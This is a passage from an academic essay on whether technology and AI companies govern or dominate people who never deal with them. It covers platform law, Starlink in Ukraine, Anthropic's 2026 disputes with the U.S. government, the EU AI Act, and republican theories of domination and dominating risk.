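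American courts have declined to treat platforms as governments. Prager University, a conservative media organisation and not a university, sued Google because YouTube had kept advertisements off some of its videos and hidden others from people who filter out sensitive material. It argued that YouTube performed a public function by hosting everyone's speech and so had to respect the First Amendment. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. A private body counts as the state on this ground only if it does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done, and hosting speech does not qualify. The court held that *Marsh*, the company town case, did not apply because YouTube does not run a town. The Supreme Court went further in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show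 as the platform's own expression.

These decisions concern who must obey the First Amendment, so they leave open whether platforms govern their users. Private employers don't have to obey it either, yet they give their workers orders. The courts also have good reasons for caution. If the First Amendment bound YouTube as it binds the state, YouTube would have to host a great deal of lawful abuse that most of its users want removed. Klonick concludes that lawyers should stop trying to fit platforms into constitutional categories and study them as private systems of government.

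### People who never joined

Sellers, posters and shoppers have all chosen to deal with a platform, if only by opening an account. Platforms also affect people who have not, and Amazon may do this by raising prices elsewhere. The FTC alleges that Amazon buries sellers in its search results if they charge less on other sites. Suppose a woman sells a lamp for $20 on Amazon and pays half of that in fees, keeping $10. On her own website she could charge $15 and keep nearly all of it. If she expects Amazon to punish her for this, she will charge $20 in both places, and a customer who has never used Amazon will pay $5 too much. Amazon then governs the seller even on her own website, while the customer loses money but is not governed. The trial in the FTC's case should begin in late March 2027, though Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over the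 date.

Google's search engine comes closer to governing outsiders. Van Loo describes a law student whom strangers online falsely accused of having "slept her way into Yale". The accusation appeared in searches for her name and came up in her job interviews. If she asks Google to hide the page, Google has to choose between her and whoever wrote it, and it usually declines to intervene. She would be in the same position if she had never used Google, so a company can decide a dispute in which a non-user has a great deal at stake. But Google gives her no order that she could disobey, so on Hale's definition it does not govern her, even though judging disputes is one of the main things governments do.

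The worst case is Myanmar, where the army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission in 2018 called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and reported that about 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. It called for the top generals to be investigated for genocide. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hatred in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective.

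Gowder traces Facebook's dominance in Myanmar partly to subsidised internet access that the company arranged with local providers. The army then used the platform to distribute propaganda. In 2018, Reuters found that only two Burmese speakers had been reviewing posts for Facebook at the start of 2015, and the company admitted that it had not done enough. It is hard to know how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, since the army had persecuted the Rohingya long before the platform existed. The UN fact-finding mission called for a proper study of the link between posts and attacks.

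A Rohingya farmer with no phone did not live under Facebook's rules, and the army ordered and carried out the killing. But Facebook governed the people who were spreading hatred of him, and it failed to enforce its rules against their posts. A state that lets pirates sail from its harbours wrongs the people they rob without ruling them, and the farmer's complaint against Facebook has the same form. This kind of complaint helps explain why Gowder wants non-users to share in governing platforms. He also thinks that Facebook probably shouldn't have been in Myanmar at all.

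In Ukraine a company's decisions affected outsiders because their army depended on it. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Accounts of what Musk did that autumn differ. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that he had switched off coverage near Crimea to stop an attack by Ukrainian sea drones. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and Musk had refused to enable it. In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident. Three people familiar with it said Musk had ordered coverage cut in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a counteroffensive. Troops lost contact with one another, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX suggested that the report was inaccurate.

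In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Alina Utrata writes that Musk deliberately cut Starlink service to thwart the Ukrainians. The evidence that he did so deliberately is fairly strong, but his motive is less certain. The forum also quotes a senior Pentagon official who recalled a series of meetings about what could be done, when the department had no contract to hold Musk to. More recently, SpaceX has worked with Ukraine's government. In February 2026 it began blocking terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with the authorities, because Russian troops had been using smuggled ones.

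If Reuters is right, Musk's order may have made a villager living under Russian occupation near Beryslav wait longer for the Ukrainian army, which arrived in November. She depended on the army, which depended on SpaceX, so she depended on a company she had no dealings with. But SpaceX had not told her to do anything. The case that it governed the soldiers is stronger, since it decided where they could use Starlink and could cut them off.

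In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not agree to a deal over its minerals. Musk called the report false, while Taggart and Schindler attribute the threat to Musk himself. Such a threat would have worked like the imagined one against Malawi's ministries, and could have brought the villager's whole country under somebody's orders. On Reuters' account, though, the United States would have been giving those orders, through SpaceX.

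Many governments have come to depend on a technology company in peacetime. In the same forum, Sarah Logan notes that Indonesia has moved its immigration service onto Amazon's servers, and that the Philippine police have done the same with licensing. Even a traveller who has never bought anything from Amazon needs its servers to be working to get through the airport in Jakarta. Amazon is not reported to have used this dependence to tell Indonesia what its immigration rules should be. If it tried, Indonesia could move the service to another provider, but probably not immediately.

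## Whether a company that answers to a state can be said to govern

If American negotiators did threaten to cut off Starlink to get a deal over Ukraine's minerals, SpaceX was only the tool they used. This suggests an objection to every theory that treats companies as governments. A state can fine a company, break it up or cancel its charter, so the company keeps its power only as long as the state puts up with it. According to the objection, writers who call technology companies "quasi-sovereign" are really describing powerful subjects. The argument has two premises:

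1. A body governs only if no higher body can overrule it.
2. A state can overrule any company within its reach.
3. So companies do not govern.

Thomas Hobbes would have accepted the second premise. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that a company of merchants has only the power the sovereign allows it. But he also complained about the great number of corporations, which he called "lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compared to worms. A commonwealth is a body that governs, so Hobbes apparently thought a subordinate body could govern.

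In 2026 the United States government twice tried to overrule Anthropic, and the results show how far the second premise holds for a frontier AI company.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their later dispute, mostly from facts that neither side disputed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough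 to be used in warfare without human control, and it thought that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the terms. It also could not change a model or switch it off after delivering it.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of military contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, even though the second implied that the Pentagon could not do without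 it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He said no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

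If Hegseth was right about the veto, Anthropic was trying to govern part of the American state. Some evidence supports his view. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander who needs Anthropic's permission is taking orders in Hale's sense, provided that losing Claude would be a serious penalty. But Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, which would put it in the position of Alchian and Demsetz's shopper, who has no reason to feel ruled by a grocer.

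### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made two designations, though news reports often mention only one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the two rested on different statutes, and each went to a different court.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
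| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already suspended the government's measures in March, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In August she struck down the designation under § 3252, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

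The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the designation under § 4713. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. After a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, the Pentagon had also come to doubt whether it would work as needed. Lin had looked at similar incidents and thought them minor. Some refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation.

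The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of this disagreement, since a supplier can create a risk under the second wording without being an enemy. It does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Katsas thought the timing showed otherwise, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any government work, and the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term. His reasoning appears in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

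Katsas's timeline is good evidence about why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains Hegseth's wider order less well. A failed negotiation over military contracts is no reason to stop a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude for its payroll. The wider order was part of Lin's case, and she found that no statute allowed it. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain but not organise a general boycott.

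The dispute is not over. After losing in San Francisco, the Pentagon maintained that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the petition because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

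The government could hurt Anthropic badly. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But the government did not get the contract it wanted, and it never used the Defense Production Act to force one. Anthropic is still not sovereign, because it could refuse only under American law, which generally lets a business decline a contract, and it needed a federal judge to protect it from some of the consequences. The state kept final authority but exercised it through its courts, and Hegseth could not overrule the company at will.

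### The June export directive

The government met much less resistance in June. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence to export a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the letter counted Anthropic's own foreign employees as foreign persons and made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

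Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days before. It could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of it. But an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department later let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners and withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

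Ten days before the letter, the same administration had promised a lighter approach to advanced AI in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. The order calls for a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before deployment. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials may not use the framework to create a licensing system, GovCIO Media reported. The letter to Anthropic did not strictly break this promise, because it relied on export law rather than the framework, but a company that had read the order would not have expected to need a licence by 12 June.

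The directive is the best evidence that a state can overrule an AI company. An official signed a letter, and within a day nobody outside Anthropic could use its best models. But Anthropic still decided some of what happened, because the letter concerned only foreigners and American customers lost Fable 5 through the company's choice of how to comply. The directive also restricted access to the models but not their development, so it would have done little to reduce the risk from what such models might do inside the company that makes them.

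The executive order has a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting models from cyberattacks. A state that can overrule a company might not use that power to address the danger that most concerns people outside the company.

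### Rivals, instruments or partners

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that control of AI is passing to a few firms whose influence rivals that of governments. Hegseth assumed something similar when he complained about a veto. Anthropic's refusal in February fits this view, since the company turned down the Pentagon's terms even though the Pentagon was worth far more to its reputation than it was worth to the Pentagon. But in June Anthropic complied at once with an order that made it lose every customer for its newest products. A company that rivalled the American state would have had some way to resist.

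Taggart and Schindler, in the *Oligarchic sovereignty* forum, instead see the companies as instruments of states. The export directive and the threat to use the Defense Production Act support this view. It fits Anthropic less well, since the company refused its government's most insistent request in February and then sued the government.

A third possibility is that companies and states rule together. Ian Bremmer's later work describes their power as fusing. The forum's own examples include the plan to let a technology company tax people and run courts in Nevada, which only the state could have authorised. Some events of spring 2026 also look like a partnership. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban in court, Amodei was discussing Mythos with the White House, and the National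 Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started using it. Executive Order 14409 would make this kind of cooperation routine.

Partnership is probably the best of the three descriptions, as long as it allows for unequal partners. The government can cut off a company's sales with a letter, whereas Anthropic could at most withhold one product among several. But the government depends on Anthropic's staff to tell it what the models can do. The company knows first when a new model is dangerous, so it can make decisions about the model that officials can't overrule because they haven't heard about them. The order's voluntary framework would narrow this gap in knowledge, but only for companies that join it, and only shortly before they deploy a model.

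Knowing that a company answers to a state, or rivals one in wealth or influence, is not enough to show whether it governs anyone. The nawab's officials in Bengal answered to the East India Company, yet they governed the villagers whose taxes they collected. A company as rich or influential as a state could still give orders only to its own staff.

### Governing under a higher authority

The objection's other premise, that a body governs only if nobody can overrule it, is much easier to reject. Until 1907 Allegheny was a city of well over 100,000 people across the river from Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania's legislature let the two cities vote together on whether to merge, and Pittsburgh's more numerous voters outvoted Allegheny's, most of whom were opposed. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that a state may enlarge, shrink or abolish its cities as it pleases. Pennsylvania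 could therefore have abolished Allegheny at any time. But Allegheny had spent decades taxing its residents and arresting them for breaking its laws, so it had clearly governed them.

Churches show that a higher authority may also choose not to use its power. In *Hosanna-Tabor v. EEOC* (2012), a Lutheran school dismissed Cheryl Perich, a teacher who had been on sick leave and threatened to sue under disability law. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against her, because the school counted her as a minister and the Constitution leaves the choice of ministers to churches. The church therefore had the final say over her job, even though the state claims authority over everyone in its territory.

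Employers are an intermediate case. Congress could forbid them to fire people for what they say on their own time, and some states partly do. Where no such law exists, a worker fired for criticising the company online cannot get a court to overturn her dismissal merely because a legislature could have protected her.

These examples suggest that a body can govern people in one part of life while answering to a higher body. If so, the objection shows only that companies aren't sovereign. It doesn't refute Anderson's argument about employers or Klonick's argument about platforms.

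A subordinate body can govern, but that does not show that Anthropic governs anyone. Allegheny governed its residents because it gave them orders and punished disobedience. Anthropic likewise governs a person only if it does to that person whatever governing involves.

Answering to a higher authority affects whether a government is legitimate more than whether it is a government. Someone wronged by a city council can complain to the state legislature and vote against the legislature's members. A worker wronged by an employer can press for a better labour law. Both belong to the public that controls the higher authority, so they have some control over how the council or employer is checked. People abroad are not part of that public.

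### When the higher authority is a foreign state

The Pentagon dispute was about what the American military could do with an American company's product, and both sides argued in terms of American interests. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. If the Pentagon had used Claude to analyze the emails of everyone in northern Malawi, the surveillance limit would not have protected the schoolteacher. The limit on autonomous weapons would have done more for foreigners, since American weapons usually kill foreigners, but she had no influence over either limit.

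The June directive treated foreigners mainly as a source of danger. It denied them access to the models on grounds of American national security, and the United States then decided when they could regain it. A hospital in Berlin that had started using Fable 5 would have lost it without any right to a hearing in Washington. Allegheny's residents lost their city in a similar way, except that they could vote for the legislature that arranged the merger.

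Foreign publics have their own governments, and some of these can pressure American companies by controlling access to their markets. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

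These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Developers who follow the code must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

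This gives Europeans a real share in controlling American companies, and some of the benefit may reach people elsewhere. If Anthropic makes a model safer to sell it in Europe, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere, because keeping two versions is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. This effect could benefit the schoolteacher, though she can't vote in European elections either.

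Controlling a market still gives a government less power than controlling a company. The table shows what a government can and cannot keep out by refusing access to its own market.

| Risk to the country's people | Can the government keep it out? |
|---|---|
| A model gives users in the country dangerous advice | Mostly; it can ban the model or demand changes, though some users will get around a ban |
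| Someone abroad uses a model to help make a virus | No; the virus can cross the border whether or not the model is on sale there |
| A model causes harm while its developer is using it internally | No; the model need never be on sale in the country |
| Thieves steal a model and use it for cyberattacks | No, although security rules for models on sale can make theft less likely |
| A foreign army uses a model in its weapons | No; the EU's Act, for example, does not cover military uses |
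| The developer's home state cuts off a service the country relies on | No, but the country can keep another supplier ready |

For the most serious risks, a government has to influence what a company does in another country, and it can do so only while the company wants to sell to its people. The EU's AI Act covers development to some extent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, so the duty to notify can arise before training is finished. But the Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California and never offers in Europe. The company could also leave the European market. It would lose a great deal of money, but Europeans would still face the same danger from a virus or a model out of control.

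The Commission also could not have helped the hospital in Berlin. The Act lets the Commission stop a company from supplying a model, but not force it to supply one, let alone against an order from Washington.

Malawi would gain very little by copying the EU's Act word for word. A frontier company could stop selling there and lose almost no revenue, so the threat of a ban would put no pressure on it. African countries might do better by adopting one law together, as Europe has, because a company would find it harder to give up a market of more than a billion people. But they would also have to deal with the company's home state. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

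A government can also bring a claim directly against the state where a company is based. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The farmers had no vote in Canada and no obvious way to control the smelter. Their government took up their case, and Canada agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded the United States damages and in 1941 held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It also limited the smelter's emissions, so the farmers in effect gained control over a foreign company through the two governments.

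Malawi would find this harder to do. Canada had agreed to the tribunal and was dealing with a much more powerful neighbour. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Malawi could sue it there only with US consent or under a treaty that allowed the suit. The farmers could also point to dead trees, while Malawi would have to complain about a catastrophe that might never happen. If it waited for the evidence, damages might be of little use to the schoolteacher.

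## Power over people who are given no orders

The smelter at Trail damaged American farmers' crops for years, but its owner never gave the farmers orders. By both Hale's and Anderson's definitions, the owner did not govern them. If governing always involves orders, companies rule outsiders only in unusual cases, such as a company town or a ministry that depends on one supplier.

Some theorists study power without starting from orders. The philosopher Philip Pettit asks whether one party can interfere with another at will, and Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm extend his theory to people whom others put at risk. The political theorist Terry Macdonald asks whether an organization's power limits what a group of people can do with their lives. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, ask who gave a company the right to decide.

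### Domination

The freedom that Anderson calls republican is the absence of domination, and Pettit has probably done more than anyone else to explain what domination is. Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, set out three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it can:

- interfere,
- with impunity and at will,
- in some of the choices open to the other party.

A party interferes with impunity if it faces no serious penalty and owes nobody an explanation, and it interferes at will if it needs no reason except that it wants to. A judge who sends a thief to prison interferes drastically in his life, but she does not dominate him if the law limits when she may do it and a higher court can reverse her.

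In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts it as interference to remove, replace or misrepresent one of a person's options, or to credibly threaten to do so. Suppose a woman walks to work along a river. A landowner could remove that option by fencing off the path, or misrepresent it by telling her falsely that the path had flooded. He could also let a vicious dog loose beside it. The path would still be open, but he would have replaced a safe walk with a dangerous one, because Pettit holds that making a bad consequence of an option more likely is a way of replacing it. A company can therefore interfere with people by endangering them, even if it never tells them to do anything.

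To dominate others, the landowner has to know what he is doing. Pettit's 1996 article described interference as "a more or less intentional attempt" to worsen someone's choices. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) illustrates this with a commuter who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat and does her no injustice. Pettit now adds that a party unaware of its power to interfere does not really have that power. A factory that discharges a chemical everyone thinks is harmless does not dominate the people downstream. It begins to dominate them once its chemists discover that the chemical causes cancer, provided nothing stops the factory from continuing the discharge.

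Pettit's theory implies that a company can dominate people who have never heard of it. He says that someone who learns only afterwards that another party had power over their basic choices was unfree at the time without noticing. Kolodny's theory is harder to apply to such people, because he thinks that people can be inferior only if they are aware of the relationship. Pettit also thinks that groups can dominate people. If lifeguards had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, he says, they would dominate everyone on the beach.

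He objects to domination only when it touches the basic liberties, which are the choices that people in a particular society need in order to flourish, such as moving house, associating with others or managing their own affairs. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Pettit distinguishes domination by the state from domination by anyone else. He groups corporations with husbands, employers and anyone who happens to be able to injure others or neglect their interests. Against all of these, people need laws that limit the stronger party's power, and they can complain to the state if it fails to improve inadequate laws. Against the state, citizens also need a share in control. If it decides to build a prison near their homes, they should have reason to regard this as tough luck and not as the result of officials' ill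 will. On Pettit's account, a company can dominate people without being their government. Those people can demand a check on the company, but this does not by itself give them a claim to help run it.

Hamilton applies the theory to technology companies whose algorithms decide what people see. These companies can influence an election from outside the country, and they change their products faster than regulators can respond. A voter who has never opened a social media account may therefore live under a government elected partly because of what an algorithm showed other voters. The company affects her in this way, but it less clearly dominates her by Pettit's test, because the algorithm interferes with other voters' choices and not with hers.

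Kolodny objects that domination, as Pettit defines it, is everywhere, because a large enough group of neighbours could always band together and ruin someone's life, and no law can remove that possibility. Pettit replies that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power. He imagines a café full of hostile racists. Together they dominate anyone they could drive out if each knows that the others would back him, but nobody has that power yet if each has kept his views to himself. Likewise, neighbours may worry both about a company that keeps a deadly virus in its freezer and about one that might acquire a virus someday, but only the first can have power over them now.

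Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), argues that a bare capacity to interfere is far too broad a test of domination. A mugger has that capacity for five minutes, whereas a slaveholder has it for as long as his society's laws and customs support him. Pettit accepts that the mugger dominates his victim. If domination requires more lasting support, many dangerous individuals would no longer count as dominating others, but large companies probably still would.

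### Risks that never lead to harm

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) ask what is wrong with putting people in danger if nothing bad happens to them. One of their cases is from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars. In December 2018 the New York Times reported that some residents were slashing the cars' tyres, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a couple named O'Polka. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the boy's mother said.

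Their other case concerns office cleaners at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained that contractors had not told them that infected people had used the rooms they were sent to clean. A Ms Carrion, who faced a similar situation at Citigroup, said she would have refused the shift had she known, and asked who guaranteed her safety.

Neither the boy nor Ms Carrion was harmed, though a self-driving test car killed a woman in nearby Tempe. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the O'Polkas and Ms Carrion had grounds for complaint whether or not anyone was hurt.

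Earlier philosophers had tried to explain complaints of this kind. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend, the gun does not go off and the friend never finds out. Aaron James says the friend had an interest in controlling his own exposure to danger. Maria Paola Ferretti holds that people who impose risks on others reduce their freedom by leaving them fewer options. John Oberdiek comes closest to describing risk as a kind of rule, since he thinks that people who endanger others claim authority they do not have over those people's lives. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that Ms Carrion's employers had actual power over her, not just presumed power, because they could decide what she was exposed to and her safety depended on their decisions.

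Maheshwari and Nyholm call a risk dominating when it leaves people's safety at the mercy of whoever imposes it. They look for a difference in power, for dependency and for arbitrariness. Ms Carrion could not expose her employers to infection in return, at least without risking her job. She depended on them because she would have had to give up a great deal to avoid the danger, whereas a swimmer who thinks a coach takes too many risks can usually find another coach. Her employers' power was arbitrary to the extent that she could not control how they used it. Since dependency and arbitrariness come in degrees, some risks dominate people more than others do. A difference in power is not required, because Maheshwari and Nyholm also think that two drunk drivers heading towards each other dominate each other.

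They argue that the decision in Chandler lay with the companies and with officials who wanted the companies' business. Google and Uber had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid California's stricter safety rules, and nothing required them to consult the people who lived there. This is good evidence that the companies could act more or less at will. The evidence that they acted with impunity is weaker, because the residents had some protection. If a car had injured the O'Polkas' son, his parents could have sued, and Arizona's voters could remove the officials who had let the companies in. But these protections would have worked mainly after an accident or at the next election.

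Maheshwari and Nyholm add that living at someone's mercy changes how people behave. A slave flatters even a kind master to keep him kind. They see something similar in people who pay for taxis because they fear the streets, or who risk prison by attacking a self-driving car. But taking a taxi is a precaution, not flattery. A slave who pleases his master will be treated better, whereas the O'Polkas could not have made the cars any safer by being polite to Google. They had reason to fear the company but no reason to defer to it, so their position was quite different from a subject's. Ms Carrion had reason both to fear and to defer, since the people who endangered her could also dismiss her.

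### Whether every driver dominates everyone else

One of three objections Maheshwari and Nyholm answer is that Ms Carrion's employers already dominated her, so the risk was only a symptom of that domination. They reply that domination varies by degree and by area of life, so an employer who already controls a cleaner's hours dominates her further by also deciding whether she will be exposed to a virus. The objection does not apply to the Chandler case, because the O'Polkas had no earlier relationship with the company that endangered them. Their case is therefore the better test of whether a company can dominate outsiders just by putting them at risk.

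Another objection is that the theory leaves out some obvious wrongs. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, which exposed them to a risk of cancer. It seems odd to say that his main wrong was to violate the babies' republican freedom. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog is also wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that such risks can be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. This does little to weaken their theory, since they never claimed that every wrongful risk is a form of domination.

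The worry about driving is more serious. Every driver exposes other people to a small chance of injury without asking them, and so does anyone who throws a frisbee in a crowded park. If that is domination, then every driver dominates everyone else, and the O'Polkas' complaint against Google also applies to any neighbour who drives. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that ordinary driving may involve some domination, but its benefits can outweigh the domination. They do not think the benefits of the Chandler trials outweighed the residents' complaint.

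This reply is rather weak. Even on this reply, a careful driver may dominate every pedestrian she passes. The distinction also depends on a comparison of benefits, which Google would dispute because safer cars could eventually save many lives.

Their own conditions suggest a better answer. A driver needs a licence, must keep to the speed limit and may go to prison for driving recklessly, so she does not act with impunity. Most people who face the risk of traffic also create it or benefit from it, and they can vote for politicians who will change the traffic laws. No pedestrian has to defer to the drivers in his town. Pettit makes the related point that the rules of the road let drivers as a group cooperate to avoid collisions but give them no plan for attacking cyclists.

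On this answer, domination depends on checks rather than on the size of the danger. A careful driver does not dominate pedestrians, but a drunk driver does for as long as he escapes the police, and a company that tests cars does to the extent that the law fails to supervise it. A well-supervised chemical plant might endanger its neighbours more than a badly supervised one and still dominate them less. People who care mainly about their safety will also want to know how great the danger is.

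Read literally, Pettit's wording about replacing options would not cover dangers that nobody can avoid. If a dam above a valley is weak, a farmer below it can move away, so the dam's owner has made the option of staying worse. But if a danger is the same wherever people live and whatever they do, none of their choices raises the probability of harm. It would be perverse to conclude that a danger interferes with people less because they cannot escape it. Pettit could reply that death removes every option a person has, so anyone who can kill people at will has power over all their choices. This reply works if the owner can open the floodgates whenever he likes. It works less well if he is merely careless, because he then decides how likely a flood is but not whether it happens.

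### Public power

In *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008), Terry Macdonald argues that power is public, and should be under democratic control, whenever it constrains the autonomy of a group of people in problematic ways (reviewed in Brandi 2009, *We the stakeholders*). In Macdonald's view, those people form a "stakeholder community" and should control that power, whether a state, a company or a charity holds it.

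Macdonald developed the theory mainly for non-governmental organisations. Suppose a foreign charity runs the only clinic in a district and decides to stop providing contraception. The charity gives local women no orders, but they lose control over an important part of their lives. On Macdonald's view, they should have a say in the charity's policy, even though donors abroad fund the charity. One woman might belong to several stakeholder communities, because a mining company and a development bank may also constrain what she can do.

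Macdonald defines public power by its effects, not by how a body is organised. If only bodies with stable and transparent institutions counted, she argues, a secretive tyranny would be "off the democratic hook". Her definition covers people who receive no orders. A chemical works has public power over the people downstream if the danger of a leak keeps them from fishing or selling their houses. But how far the definition reaches depends on which effects count as "problematic", since a successful bakery also limits what rival bakers can do.

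Macdonald and Pettit might disagree about people who do not know they are in danger. If the people who fish downstream have not heard about the leaks, they go on fishing as before. Pettit would still say that a works dominates them if it knows about the danger and is free to ignore it. It is less clear whether the works constrains their autonomy, because they make the same choices they would have made anyway. Macdonald could answer that people do not really control their lives if somebody else is secretly deciding how likely they are to be poisoned.

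Elections would be hard to organise for groups that overlap and cross borders, so Macdonald proposes other forms of control. Stakeholders would authorise a body by delegating certain tasks to it and giving it the means to carry them out. They would hold it accountable through transparency, which lets them see what it is doing, and "disempowerment", which lets them weaken it if they want it to stop. The people downstream of the chemical works could have some control over it in this way without voting. They might agree on what it could discharge, and its bank might lend only on those terms. The works would publish its test results, and if it broke the terms, the bank would call in the loan.

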